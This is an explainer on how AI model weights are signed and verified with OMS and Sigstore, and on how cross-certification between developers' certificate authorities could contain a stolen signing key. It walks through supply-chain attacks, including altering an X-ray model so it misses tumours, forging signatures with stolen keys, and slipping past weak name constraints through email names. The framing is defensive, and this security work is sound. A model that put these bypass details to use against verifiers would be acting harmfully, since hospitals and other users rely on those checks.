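# Cross-certification between AI developers' certificate authorities as a way to contain a stolen model-signing key

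## Signatures, certificates and what a stolen signing key allows

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to the files of a trained AI model, so that anyone with a copy can check who released it and whether any byte has changed since. Most of those files hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer signs with a secret key. To confirm that the key belongs to the developer, other people usually rely on a certificate authority (CA), an organisation or system that certifies who owns a key.

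In cross-certification, one certificate authority vouches for another. Red Hat's *Using Cross-Pair Certificates* describes a well-known case from the late 1990s, when branches of the US government with separate authorities needed to accept one another's certificates. AI developers could use the same technique to check one another's models while limiting what a thief could forge with one stolen key.

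Suppose a developer trains a model that reads chest X-rays and publishes the weights, and a hospital downloads them from a third-party site. Models are often distributed this way. Google pointed out in an April 2025 post about its model-signing library that different teams, and sometimes different companies, train a model, adapt it and build it into an application, passing it along through hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. An intruder at any of these points could alter the weights. The hospital's staff would be unlikely to notice, because an altered list of several million numbers looks much like the original.

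### From a hash to a certification path

The hospital's first tool is a hash, a short number of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a model of a hundred gigabytes into 256 bits. Change one bit of the model and the hash comes out completely different. The odds that an altered file happens to have the same hash are about 1 in 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to construct one that does. (A large model comes as many files, so the developer hashes each of them and signs the list, the manifest.)

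A hash alone doesn't protect a download, because an intruder who can replace the model on the download site can also replace the published hash. A digital signature addresses this by tying the hash to a key the intruder lacks. The developer generates two linked numbers, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. From the signing key and the hash h, the developer computes a signature s = Sign(signing key, h). The hospital computes the hash h′ of the file it downloaded and runs Verify(public key, h′, s). The check succeeds only if h′ equals h and s came from the matching signing key. Deriving the signing key from the public key would take an impractically long time.

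Schemes in which both sides share one secret are simpler, but they don't suit a model with thousands of users, because every hospital able to check the X-ray model could also forge it. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool for checking model files before loading them, offers such a scheme as an option, and its evaluation showed that anyone who holds the shared secret can authenticate replacement content.

With a public-key signature, the hospital no longer has to trust the download site not to alter the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model as completely eliminated. That seems right for alteration, but the site could still serve last year's version, which has known faults and a valid signature. To prevent this, *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid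 and colleagues, 2018) recommends signing a version number along with the software and having the verifier (the person or program that checks the signature) refuse anything older than what is installed.

A valid signature shows that a file came from whoever holds the signing key, as Liu and Tsai (2026) put it in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, but it doesn't show what the model is or who made it. In the worked example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA signs a Llama model that Meta trained, so the signature identifies the publisher, not the trainer. If the hospital runs a compressed copy made by someone else, the developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. Liu and Tsai say that people who run language models on their own machines typically use such copies.

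This assumes that the hospital has the right public key. If an intruder replaces it with a false one, the hospital will accept anything the intruder signs with the matching secret key. The usual remedy is a certificate, a small signed file that binds a name to a public key for a limited period. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the standard format for the internet. A certificate authority confirms the developer's identity and signs the certificate with its own key. Because that signature protects the contents, the hospital can receive the certificate over an untrusted connection, even from the same site as the model.

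Now the hospital needs the authority's public key, which a further authority may have certified in turn. The regress has to stop at a key that the hospital accepts without further proof, its trust anchor. This is usually the public key of a root authority, the one at the top, which signs its own certificate. Someone has to install it on the hospital's machines by a route that intruders can't tamper with, because no other signature vouches for it. The chain from the trust anchor to the key that signed the model is the certification path. With one authority between the root and the developer, the hospital's software works through it like this:

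1. Hash the downloaded files and compare the results with the developer's signed list.
2. Check the signature on the list, using the public key in the developer's certificate.
3. Check the signature on the developer's certificate, using the public key in the issuing authority's certificate.
4. Check the signature on the issuing authority's certificate, using the root key already on the machine.
5. Confirm that both certificates are within their dates, that neither appears on a list of withdrawn certificates, and that the name in the developer's certificate is one from which the hospital wants X-ray models.

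It is easy to overlook checking the signer's name. A certificate path can be valid and still lead to the wrong developer, so CoSAI tells users of models to first compare the signer's identity with their own written policy.

Expiry limits how long a stolen key stays useful. The web industry has cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029 (Zeltser, *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, 2026). But software has to enforce the dates correctly. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes how a flaw in Sigstore, a free signing service whose certificates should last only minutes, turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

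When a certificate can't be left to expire, the authority revokes it by adding it to a signed list, typically published every hour, day or week. Verifiers fetch the latest copy. Suppose a thief copies the signing key on day 0, the developer notices on day 20, and the authority publishes weekly. Forged models may then pass verification until day 27, and for longer on a hospital server that has no internet connection and never receives the list. Cooper and colleagues note that online queries can shorten the wait, but verifiers must then trust the service that answers them. Zeltser recounts that web browsers by default continued when a revocation check could not be completed, so compromised certificates kept working until they expired.

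### Weights, signing keys and authority keys

A thief could steal an AI developer's model weights, a signing key or a certificate authority's key, and people often confuse these thefts.

Theft of the weights is a loss of secrecy. It can't happen to the X-ray model, which the developer gave away, but the same developer may keep a stronger model secret. A thief who copies that model can run it, retrain it and pass it on. An altered copy won't have a valid signature from the developer, but a model runs just as well without one, so preventing this theft takes other measures. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) reports that an Illinois law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require large frontier developers to guard their weights against theft. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a technical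 proposal from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration so far uses synthetic evidence in place of real chips.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign files in the developer's name, though the key doesn't expose any weights. The thief could alter the public X-ray model so that it misses certain tumours, then sign the result, and the hospital's software would accept it like the original. The thief would still have to get the file to the hospital, but that may not be very hard, since the signature was needed precisely because the hospital couldn't rely on the download site.

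The thief can't use the key to sign in another developer's name. Nor can the thief create new signers, because an X.509 certificate has a field that marks its owner as an authority or an ordinary signer, and a correct verifier rejects certificates that an ordinary signer has issued. Models that the developer signed before the theft are unchanged, and their signatures are still valid. But the hospital can no longer tell an old genuine signature from a new backdated one unless it has outside evidence of when each was made.

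Two attacks in the spring of 2026 put OpenAI's signing keys at risk, though these keys sign apps rather than models. On 31 March, a malicious version of Axios, a common programming library, ran inside the process that signs the company's Mac software. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the signing certificate had probably not leaked. OpenAI replaced it anyway, because a thief could have used it to pass off other code as OpenAI's. Later, malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, code repositories that held signing certificates. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) lists the signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted". OpenAI found no misuse in either case.

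Both times, OpenAI gave its users about a month before revoking the old Mac certificate, because revocation could also block new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. It could wait because Apple runs a second check on Mac software, called notarisation, and new notarisations under the old certificate had stopped. The procedure NVIDIA gives its users for checking a model has no such second check. A model developer in OpenAI's position would have had a harder choice between revoking at once and letting forgeries pass as genuine for a month.

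An attacker may not need to copy the key. The May malware came through TanStack, a family of open-source packages. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* explains that the attacker exploited a misconfigured build pipeline and published under TanStack's own trusted identity. An attacker who controls a signing system can sign whatever a key thief could, but only until the developer removes the intruder, whereas a copied key keeps working after that.

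A thief who steals an authority's key can create new signers. The thief generates a pair of keys, issues a certificate that binds the new public key to the X-ray developer's name, and signs whatever they like. This works even if the developer's real signing key is still secure. The thief can do the same with every other name that verifiers let this authority certify. The thief still can't read anyone's weights or recover anyone's existing key, so the forgeries come from unfamiliar keys. A hospital that had kept a record of the developer's usual key could spot the change, but the standard check of a certification path doesn't include that comparison.

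In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Zeltser writes that they used one for Google's domains to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. Google had not lost a key, but browsers accepted the certificate because any authority on their trusted lists could certify any domain.

The repair also depends on which key was stolen. If it is a signer's key, the authority revokes one certificate and issues another. If the key belongs to an authority below the root, the root revokes that authority, and every honest signer under it needs a new certificate. If it is the root's key, no higher authority can revoke it, so someone has to replace the trust anchor on every verifier's machine. This is why the code-signing paper by Cooper and colleagues advises against permanent trust anchors, and why roots usually certify lower authorities and leave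 the daily signing to them.

### One root or many

The damage a stolen authority key can do depends on how many developers verifiers trust through that authority. If ten developers share one root, the hospital can check all their models by installing a single trust anchor, but a thief with the root's key can forge models from any of them. That may be an acceptable trade-off inside one organisation. Alvarez (2026), in *GenAI Security*, proposes a design for AI agent systems in which every model and other artifact chains to one hardware-protected root. Ten competitors, however, would first have to agree on who holds the key. Galexia's *PKI Interoperability Models* (2005), an overview of ways to connect authorities, warns that centralised PKI models need tight central control and unanimous support.

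Alternatively, each developer can run its own root. Each root heads a separate trust domain, which is the set of authorities, signers and verifiers under one root and one set of rules. A stolen root key then endangers only one developer, but a verifier that holds only its own domain's root can't check models from other domains. Model signing tends towards this arrangement by default. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) designed its model-signing format so that organisations can adopt it without changing their existing keys or trust models. NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its catalogue, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* directs users to download the company's own certificate to verify the signatures. A hospital that wanted models from ten such developers would have to obtain and maintain ten certificates.

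The hospital could install all ten developers' roots. If its software then accepts any root for any name, as browsers did with DigiNotar, a thief who steals any one of the ten root keys can forge models from all ten developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each root key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief can forge every developer's models is then 1% with a single shared root and 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, with ten interchangeable roots.

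In cross-certification, each developer keeps its own root, and the first developer's authority issues a certificate for the second developer's authority that limits the names it may certify. A hospital that trusts only the first developer's root can then verify signatures on the second developer's models. A thief who steals the second authority's key can get the hospital to accept forged models only under the permitted names, provided that the hospital's software enforces the limits.

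As of December 2026, no cross-certification arrangement between AI developers is publicly known, though a private one could exist. CoSAI calls for "bridging mechanisms", by which it means translation between signature formats. For now, anyone who wants to bridge AI developers' certificate authorities would have to draw on existing certificate standards and what governments and companies have learned from cross-certifying authorities for other purposes.

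## How model weights are signed and checked

The X-ray developer could sign with OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the format that NVIDIA uses. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents OMS as a way to put one signature on every part of a model, including its weights, configuration files and sometimes datasets. Sigstore, the open-source project behind the free signing service, maintains a library that signs and checks models in this format.

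### From files to a signature

Suppose the X-ray model has two files of weights and a configuration file that sets how the software scales each image's brightness. If the developer signed each file separately, an intruder could pair this year's weights with last year's configuration. All the signatures would be valid, but the model might misread X-rays. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) raises this objection to per-file signing. The developer could instead sign one file containing everything, but then a user who needs only part of the model would have to download and hash all of it.

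OMS avoids both problems by hashing the files separately and signing the list of hashes. The signing program works in this order:

1. It hashes every file in the model's folder, using SHA-256 unless the developer chooses another method. It skips the housekeeping files of Git, a version-control system, and any other files that the developer excludes.
2. It writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash.
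3. It encodes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for claims about software, and a type field marks this claim as a model signature.
4. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in a wrapper called a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE).
5. It puts the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, a small file that also holds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

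For files f₁ to fₙ with paths p₁ to pₙ and a hash function H, the manifest is M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))} and the signature is s = Sign(signing key, encode(M)). The signature covers only the manifest, so a bigger model takes longer to hash but hardly any longer to sign. A developer that later corrects the configuration file must sign a new manifest, but the hashes of the weights stay the same.

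The bundle is separate from the model's files. CoSAI prefers this because putting the signature inside the model would mean adapting a growing number of model formats. However, an intruder can delete the bundle, so signing protects the hospital only if its software refuses unsigned models.

CoSAI also considered encoding the manifest as a software bill of materials or a container image description, but found that these do more than a signature needs. For the envelope, it considered the older standards PKCS#7 and COSE, which suit more complex workflows and are harder to implement.

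### Checking a signed model

The hospital's software first uses the contents of the bundle to check the signer and the signature. If both are valid, it extracts the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the signed value. It rejects the model if any hash doesn't match. In Red Hat's demonstration, a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model passed the check, then failed after someone deleted its configuration file.

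CoSAI advises checking the signer first. This saves time because the software can reject an unknown signer almost at once, whereas hashing a large model can take minutes. A verifier can also check only the files it will use, which helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats.

The signer and the verifier must hash the files the same way. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* documents the settings, and the library can usually detect which ones the signer used. The list of excluded files needs more care. Sigstore intends it for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the developer won't distribute. Excluding a README file is harmless, but if the hospital excludes a script that loads the model, an intruder can change that script and the model will still pass the check.

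CoSAI advises the hospital to verify the model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Developers should sign as early as possible. NVIDIA signs a model after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publication, so an insider who altered the weights earlier would get a genuine NVIDIA signature on the altered version. CoSAI therefore suggests one signed statement at the end of training and another at publication. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an insider attack at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where an intern sabotaged AI models.

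A correct signature also doesn't make a file safe to open. Google (2025) warns that some formats for saving models let an attacker hide code that runs when the model loads. If the developer signs a file containing such code, whether by mistake or on purpose, it will pass verification. CoSAI proposes a local policy that can refuse files in risky formats, such as Python's pickle, no matter who signed them.

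### What hashing costs

The Sigstore project expects hashing to be the slowest part of both signing and checking, because the program has to read every byte. NVIDIA's catalogue lists a signed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 131.43 GB. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) put the largest models above 1 TB.

Published hashing speeds differ a good deal. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a model of 8.6 GB, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the hash function. That is about 0.33 GB per second at the slow end. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256 would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. Applied to the Llama entry and to a model of 1 TB, these speeds give:

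| Hashing speed | 131 GB model | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s (slowest case in Gan and Ghodsi) | 6.6 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1.4 GB/s (low end from Spoczynski and Melara) | 1.6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 2.8 GB/s (high end from Spoczynski and Melara) | 47 seconds | 6 minutes |

Spoczynski and Melara also write that hashing a 100 GB model with SHA-256 can take several minutes. Their figure for the 10,000 models implies 36 to 72 seconds, so that estimate is probably too high for a modern server with fast storage.

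A computer with many cores can hash several files at once, but SHA-256 has to process each file from beginning to end, because each step uses the result of the one before. Red Hat notes that Hugging Face recommends weight files of around 20 GB. At that size, the Llama model would come as seven files, and seven cores would hash them in about a minute even at the slowest speed in the table. More cores wouldn't help, since each file can use only one.

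To use more cores, the developer can have the library cut files into pieces, called shards, and list a hash for each shard. With 1 GB shards, the Llama model has roughly 132 of them. Sixteen cores would need nine rounds of about three seconds each, or 27 seconds in total, if the disk can deliver nearly 5 GB per second.

Smaller shards would spread the work more evenly but lengthen the manifest. At 1 MB per shard, the same model would need more than 130,000 entries. spencerschrock (2025) reported in *change default shard size to 1GB*, a code change to the library, that moving from about 1 MB to 1 GB shrank the manifest by 99.9% and sped up hashing by 5% to 87%, depending on the model. By default, the library hashes whole files rather than shards. It also supports BLAKE3, a hash function that can work on many parts of one file at once without shards.

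### Hashing on the graphics processor

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of small calculations at once. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, uses this to hash a model after it has loaded into GPU memory. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them in parallel. It then builds a Merkle tree by repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left.

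PyTorch, a common library for running models, scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, which complicates hashing. Gan and Ghodsi first tried copying the layers into one continuous block, but this doubled the memory needed. Producing a separate hash for each layer avoided the copy but was usually slower. The best method in most tests read the layers in place using a lookup table, and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

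On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, this method was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU. The highest figure came from hashing GPT2-XL with SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the default in OMS, the A6000 was at most 30 times as fast, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times the CPU's speed on GPT2-XL. The CPU hashed the model in sequence, so a CPU that hashed shards in parallel would narrow the gap. GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, was the largest model tested, and the Llama model wouldn't fit on either card.

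The hospital couldn't use Sentry to check an ordinary OMS signature. A Merkle tree over blocks of GPU memory gives a different value from a SHA-256 hash of a file, so the developer would have to sign Sentry's hashes as well. Signing with Sentry also copies the developer's signing key into GPU memory, which could expose it to theft. Many organisations keep such keys in hardware that never releases them. A developer could avoid copying the key by computing the hashes on the GPU and signing them elsewhere.

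Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, focus more on tampering after a model is checked but before it is used. If a CPU checks the model and then sends it to a GPU, an attacker with access to the memory or the connection could alter the weights in between. Their design hashes the model on the GPU that will run it, inside a hardware-protected area that lets outsiders verify which software it is running. It processes models too big for GPU memory in chunks. After a small change to the weights, it needs to rehash only the affected branches of the Merkle tree.

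The GPU hashing works on current hardware, but the hardware proof depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending the protected area to GPUs, which Spoczynski and Melara list as a future capability. They estimate, but have not measured, that the time for a 100 GB model will fall from minutes to seconds, which seems plausible. They give the speed of the link between main memory and the GPU as 32 GB per second, so the Llama model would take at least four seconds to reach the GPU, a transfer it needs anyway in order to run. At that speed, another of their figures, less than a millisecond per gigabyte, is possible only for data already on the GPU.

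For the hospital, a minute or two of hashing whenever the server restarts is a minor delay. The delay matters more to a cloud company that starts hundreds of copies a day and wants each one ready in seconds. Such a company may be tempted to check the model once and trust the stored copy from then on, which leaves it vulnerable to anyone who can tamper with its storage.

### Which key signs

OMS accepts several kinds of key, and the choice affects what a thief can steal and how the developer recovers.

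The simplest method is to sign with a plain key pair and no certificate. The bundle then contains no certified owner's name or expiry date, and no authority can revoke the key. If a thief copies it, the developer has to reach every hospital and persuade each one to replace the public key. A self-signed certificate adds a name and dates, but only the developer vouches for them, and Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage such certificates.

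With a certificate chain, an authority vouches for the developer. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, the developer supplies the signing key, the matching certificate and, optionally, further certificates that link that certificate to a root. The bundle carries the chain to the verifier. It could probably carry a cross-certificate too, so cross-certification between developers might not need a new signature format. The library can also sign through PKCS #11, a standard interface to hardware that stores keys and makes them much harder to copy.

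By default, the library uses short-lived certificates tied to a login. When an employee or an automated system logs in, Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method for every machine-learning pipeline. The method leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, though a thief who takes over the login can still sign. The login can come from Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and an organisation that doesn't want to depend on Sigstore's public service can point the library to its own authority.

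### Who signs today

NVIDIA is the clearest example of model signing at large scale. Its catalogue marks signed models with a badge. As of April 2026, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models automatically compared downloads with checksums, but users had to verify signatures themselves with a separate tool. Checksums catch damaged downloads, but an intruder who can change both the model and its checksums could get a forged model past a user who relies on the automatic check.

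IBM signs its Granite models with the login method, using an IBM email address and IBM's own login service. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reported around the format's launch in 2025 that Google was prototyping the format for its model hub, Kaggle. Deployment tools also have some support for signed models. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates them in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

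Adoption beyond this seems limited. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Red Hat, among others, but a company can help write a format without signing its own models. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, which NVIDIA and IBM have reached, a signature ties a model's contents to its creator. At the second, signatures also link a model to the models and data it came from. At the third, they cover detailed claims about training and compliance that software can check against a policy. OMS has room for such claims, but Maruseac and colleagues list support for them as future work.

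### Whose signature to accept

A developer can sign a model using only the default settings, but the hospital verifying it has to tell the library whom it trusts. Sigstore's *model_signing* states that for verification "there are no sensible defaults that can be used". The hospital has to compare the bundle's contents with something it already has, since a forger can make their own bundle.

With the login method, the hospital gives the expected identity and the service that confirmed it. For Granite, these are IBM's email address and IBM's login service. The hospital gives both because a different login service might let someone else register the same address.

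The commands that Maruseac and colleagues and NVIDIA publish for checking signatures with certificates take the model, the signature and a root certificate, but not the signer's name. That works for NVIDIA's models if NVIDIA's certificate leads only to NVIDIA's own signing keys. If the root leads to several developers' keys, as in a cross-certified system, the hospital's own software would have to check the signer's name.

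For a bridge, the verifier would also have to reject expired and revoked certificates, enforce limits on the names that each authority may certify (name constraints), and apply any rules on how carefully an authority checks identities (certificate policies). Neither the introduction to OMS nor Sigstore's signing documentation specifies which of these checks a verifier makes. Before relying on the library for a bridge, a developer should test it with certificates that it should reject, such as one for a forbidden name.

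CoSAI treats a signature as a claim by a named party. The user decides beforehand whose claims to believe and can withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. A hospital can therefore stop trusting a compromised developer without waiting for anyone's permission, but its staff have to choose the right root or identity to trust at the start. NVIDIA tells users to fetch the certificate from the same catalogue service that offers the models, so an intruder who controlled that service could give a first-time user a forged model and a matching false certificate.

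## How one certificate authority certifies another

Suppose the hospital already uses a speech-transcription model from developer A and has installed that developer's trust anchor, root A. The X-ray developer runs a separate root, B, which the hospital's software doesn't trust. Authority A issues a cross-certificate for B so that the hospital can check the X-ray model.

### What a cross-certificate contains

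Root B already has a certificate, which it signed itself. The cross-certificate from A is a second certificate for the same authority and the same key:

| Field | B's own root certificate | Cross-certificate from A |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (the key's owner) | B | B |
| Public key | B's public key | B's public key |
| Issuer | B | A |
| Key that signed it | B's secret key | A's secret key |
| Who chooses the dates and limits | B | A |

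*The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, 2020), a study of the practice on the web, defines it in the same way, as two certificates that share a subject and a public key but have different issuers and signatures. To check a certificate that B issued, a verifier looks for an authority certificate whose subject is B and tries the public key in it. Either certificate works, so when A certifies B, B doesn't have to reissue any certificates or sign any models again.

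Standards use the word "cross-certificate" more loosely. Cooper and colleagues, in their 2008 standard for internet certificates, apply it to any authority certificate whose issuer and subject are different entities. Brockhaus, von Oheimb and colleagues (2025), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure: Certificate Management Protocol*, distinguish cross-certificates between two administrative domains from those within one. They add that people usually mean the first kind, which is the kind AI developers would exchange.

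Under this protocol, B requests the certificate and A decides what goes into it. A may shorten the validity period that B asked for or add restrictions. A must check that B holds the secret key, for example by having B sign a value. The certificate covers only that key, so B normally needs a new certificate when it replaces its root key.

### One-way, mutual and subordinate

The certificate from A works in one direction. The hospital can now check the X-ray model, but a clinic that trusts only root B can't check A's transcription model unless B also certifies A. Brockhaus and colleagues note that two authorities may certify each other but don't have to. If they do, each sets its own limits and can revoke the certificate it issued without the other's consent.

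A could instead make B a subordinate authority. In a hierarchy, all verifiers start from the same root and no authority certifies one above it. The certificate that A issues to B could look much the same in both cases, but the X-ray developer's other customers would have different trust anchors installed. With cross-certification, they trust root B directly, so if A revokes its certificate for B, the hospital stops accepting the X-ray model but the other customers are unaffected. If B were a subordinate and everyone relied on root A, every customer would stop accepting the model after the same revocation.

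### Finding a path

Before the hospital's software can check a certification path, it has to find one. Suppose that root B has certified a lower authority, B1, for daily work, and that B1 has certified the X-ray developer's signing key under the name release.xray.example. With an arrow for "issued a certificate to", the path is:

root A → root B → B1 → release.xray.example

Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues (2005), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure: Certification Path Building*, a guide for programmers, suggest a depth-first search. The software follows one branch as far as it goes, then backs up to the last choice and tries another. Starting from the signer, the search might go like this:

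1. The signer's certificate gives B1 as its issuer.
2. The software looks for certificates whose subject is B1. It finds one, which gives B as its issuer.
3. It looks for certificates whose subject is B and finds two. It tries B's own root certificate first. B issued this to itself, and the hospital doesn't trust B, so the branch is a dead end.
4. The software goes back to B and tries the cross-certificate. The issuer is A, the hospital's trust anchor, so the path is complete.

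A program that always took the first issuer it found would have stopped at step 3 and rejected a genuine model. A better program sorts the candidate certificates first, for example by preferring one whose issuer is already a trust anchor and discarding any that have expired.

The software also needs a copy of the cross-certificate. It can fetch one from a directory or from a web address inside another certificate, but a hospital server with no internet connection can do neither. The X-ray developer could put the cross-certificate in the signature bundle, and could probably add it to old bundles too, because the signature covers only the manifest.

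When two authorities certify each other, software that doesn't check for repeats can loop from A to B and back to A. A valid path can't contain the same certificate twice, and Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues recommend also refusing to repeat any pair of name and public key. In their example of six authorities with 22 certificates between them, software that avoids only repeated certificates could try 5,092,429 paths from one authority to a signer under another. On the web, Hiller and colleagues found one authority certificate with more than 45 million valid paths. A handful of AI developers with a few cross-certificates would have far fewer paths, but their verifiers would still need software that can go back and try another path when one fails.

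### Checking the path

The software checks the path in the opposite direction, from the trust anchor down to the signer. It tests each certificate's signature, dates and revocation status, just as it would on a path within one trust domain. Under the 2008 standard by Cooper and colleagues, it also confirms that:

1. the issuer's name matches the subject of the previous certificate;
2. the names in the certificate are ones that earlier certificates permit;
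3. the certificate satisfies any policy that the hospital or an earlier certificate requires.

For every certificate except the last, the software also confirms that the subject is an authority, that its key may sign certificates, and that the path hasn't already reached its limit on the number of authorities. It then uses the subject's public key to check the next certificate and applies any new limits to the rest of the path.

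Suppose the cross-certificate permits only names under xray.example and allows one further authority after B. The software keeps track of these values as it goes:

| After processing | Key for the next check | Permitted names | Further authorities allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root A (start) | A's | Any | 3 |
| A → B | B's | xray.example and names under it | 1 |
| B → B1 | B1's | No change | 0 |
| B1 → signer | Signer's, for the manifest | – | – |

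The count starts at three because the path has three certificates, so it sets no limit at first. The cross-certificate lowers it to one, and B1 reduces it to zero. If B1 had certified another authority, the software would have rejected the path. The software would also reject a certificate from B1 for release.a.example, a name that belongs to developer A, even if the signature and dates were correct.

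The revocation check depends on three certificate authorities. A reports whether it has revoked the cross-certificate, B reports whether it has revoked B1's certificate, and B1 reports whether it has revoked the signer's. The hospital therefore has to obtain revocation lists from B and B1, though it may have no other dealings with them.

### How trust spreads

Suppose that B also certifies a third developer's root, C. The hospital's software may find the path A → B → C and accept C's models, although A never agreed to vouch for C. The checking procedure has no separate rule for cross-certificates, so it accepts C like any other authority that B has certified, unless a limit in one of the certificates prevents it.

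Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues name such unintended paths as one of two main concerns about cross-certification. The other is that a domain with strict rules may end up trusting one with lax rules. A might not know that C is involved, since B can certify C without telling A. Hiller and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks cross-signs on the web.

Extra paths also make trust harder to withdraw. Suppose A has certified both B and a fourth developer, D, and D has also certified B. A thief steals B's key, and A revokes its certificate for B. The hospital's software can no longer use the path A → B, so it tries A → D → B. It will still accept the forgeries unless D also revokes its certificate for B or A has limited what D may vouch for.

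### Permitted and excluded names

Name constraints are the most useful limit against a thief. Without them, a thief with B's root key could sign a fake version of developer A's transcription model, and the hospital would accept it because of the cross-certificate.

If A permits the domain name xray.example, the constraint also covers names that add parts to the left, such as release.xray.example, but not xray-models.example. A can also exclude names, and an exclusion overrides a permission. Later certificates in the path can tighten these limits but not loosen them, because the software accepts only names that every certificate permits and none excludes.

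This also blocks the path to C. If B certifies C for names under c.example, the software accepts only names that are under both xray.example and c.example. No name is under both, so the hospital rejects every domain name that C certifies, even if A doesn't know that C exists.

However, a constraint on one type of name has no effect on other types. Suppose A limits domain names to xray.example but doesn't limit email addresses. A thief with B's key could issue a certificate that contains only the address release@a.example. Under the 2008 standard, the certificate is acceptable because it has no domain name to check. This could matter for models because IBM already identifies the signer of its Granite models by an email address. A should therefore limit every type of name that verifiers might read, and the hospital should insist on one type of name.

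The notation can also cause mistakes. For email, xray.example permits addresses at that exact host, while .xray.example, with a leading dot, permits addresses at hosts below it but not at xray.example itself. Someone who copies the domain-name rule unchanged for email could block genuine signers.

Name constraints restrict only the names in certificates, not the name of a model, the file paths in a manifest or the title on a download page. A thief with B's key could label a malicious model "Developer A Transcription 4", sign it as release.xray.example and pass every check of the certification path. The hospital would notice only if its software also required transcription models to be signed under developer A's certified name. The thief can also forge any of the X-ray developer's own models, because the constraints don't distinguish between them.

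### Path length

The path-length limit sets how many other authorities may appear between B and the signer. Without a limit, B can certify C, C can certify another authority, and so on. With a limit of zero, B must certify signers directly, so it has to use its root key for daily work, which makes that key easier to steal.

A path-length limit of one permits one authority below B, so B can use B1 and keep its root key offline. But the software counts authorities without regard to who runs them, so the limit also permits the path A → B → C → signer, with C in the place that A meant for B1. A path-length limit therefore can't replace name constraints if B uses lower authorities.

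(The count leaves out certificates that an authority issues to itself, which it may need when it changes keys. Name constraints skip these certificates too, though they still apply to the signer's certificate at the end of the path.)

### Policies and policy mapping

Certificate policies can also cover how signers protect their keys. Each policy has a numbered label, and different domains use different labels, so A can include a policy mapping in the cross-certificate to declare one of B's policies equivalent to one of its own.

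Suppose A has a policy called Strict, which requires signing keys to stay in secure hardware, and B has a similar policy called Hardware. In the cross-certificate, A lists Strict and maps it to Hardware. The hospital requires Strict, so its software checks B's certificates for Hardware. If the certificates for B1 and the signer both list Hardware, the path satisfies Strict.

If the signer's certificate lists only B's weaker policy, Basic, no acceptable policy is left, but the path can still pass because the software doesn't require one by default. Either the hospital must turn on this requirement in its settings or A must write it into the cross-certificate. A should also rule out anyPolicy, a special label that an authority can use to match any policy the software expects.

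Without a mapping, the hospital's software can't recognise B's policies, so a hospital that insists on Strict rejects the X-ray model. But if A maps the policies and doesn't limit further mapping, B can declare C's policy equivalent to Hardware. The hospital will then treat C's signing keys as Strict, even if C lets staff keep them on their laptops. A can prevent this by setting the field that inhibits further mapping to a value of zero. The software then accepts A's own mapping but ignores any later in the path.

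Setting this field complicates the search for paths, which is why Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues called it fortunate in 2005 that issuers rarely set it. For AI developers trying to contain a stolen key, the field seems worth the added complexity, particularly if their paths are short.

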